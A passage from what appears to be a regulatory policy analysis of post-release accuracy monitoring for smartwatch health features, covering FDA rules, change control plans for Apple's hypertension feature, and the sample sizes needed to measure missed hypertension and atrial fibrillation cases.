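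US rules do little to fill this gap. Special controls can include requirements after release, but none of the five for consumer PPG software requires continued measurement of accuracy. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on monitoring after release, but only for devices that use generative AI, so the request would not cover an ordinary AF classifier.

The check is stronger when the manufacturer changes the software. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans that let a company make agreed changes without a new application. Under the plan for the hypertension feature, Apple may retrain the model, give it demographic data or reduce the minimum data needed for a notification, but only if a new study shows that the updated version is no worse than the original. A change in who buys the watch or how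 they wear it would not trigger a study.

To find missed cases, a company would have to test a random sample of users who had no notification against the reference standard. This is practical for hypertension. In the PMDA's counts, about 22% of people without a notification had hypertension. At that rate, a company could lend home blood pressure monitors to 300 such users and estimate the share with hypertension to within about five percentage points.

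Measuring an AF detector's sensitivity after release would take many ECG patches. If 1% of users without an alert have intermittent AF, and 18 to 34% of those have an episode in a given week, then 1,000 week-long patches would find only two or three people with an episode. Finding about 30 could take 10,000 patches or more. The redesigned study, run before release, could find about 30 among roughly 170 people with known intermittent AF. These people are only a proxy for actual users, but so few are needed that requiring a measured sensitivity before release seems reasonable for an AF detector.
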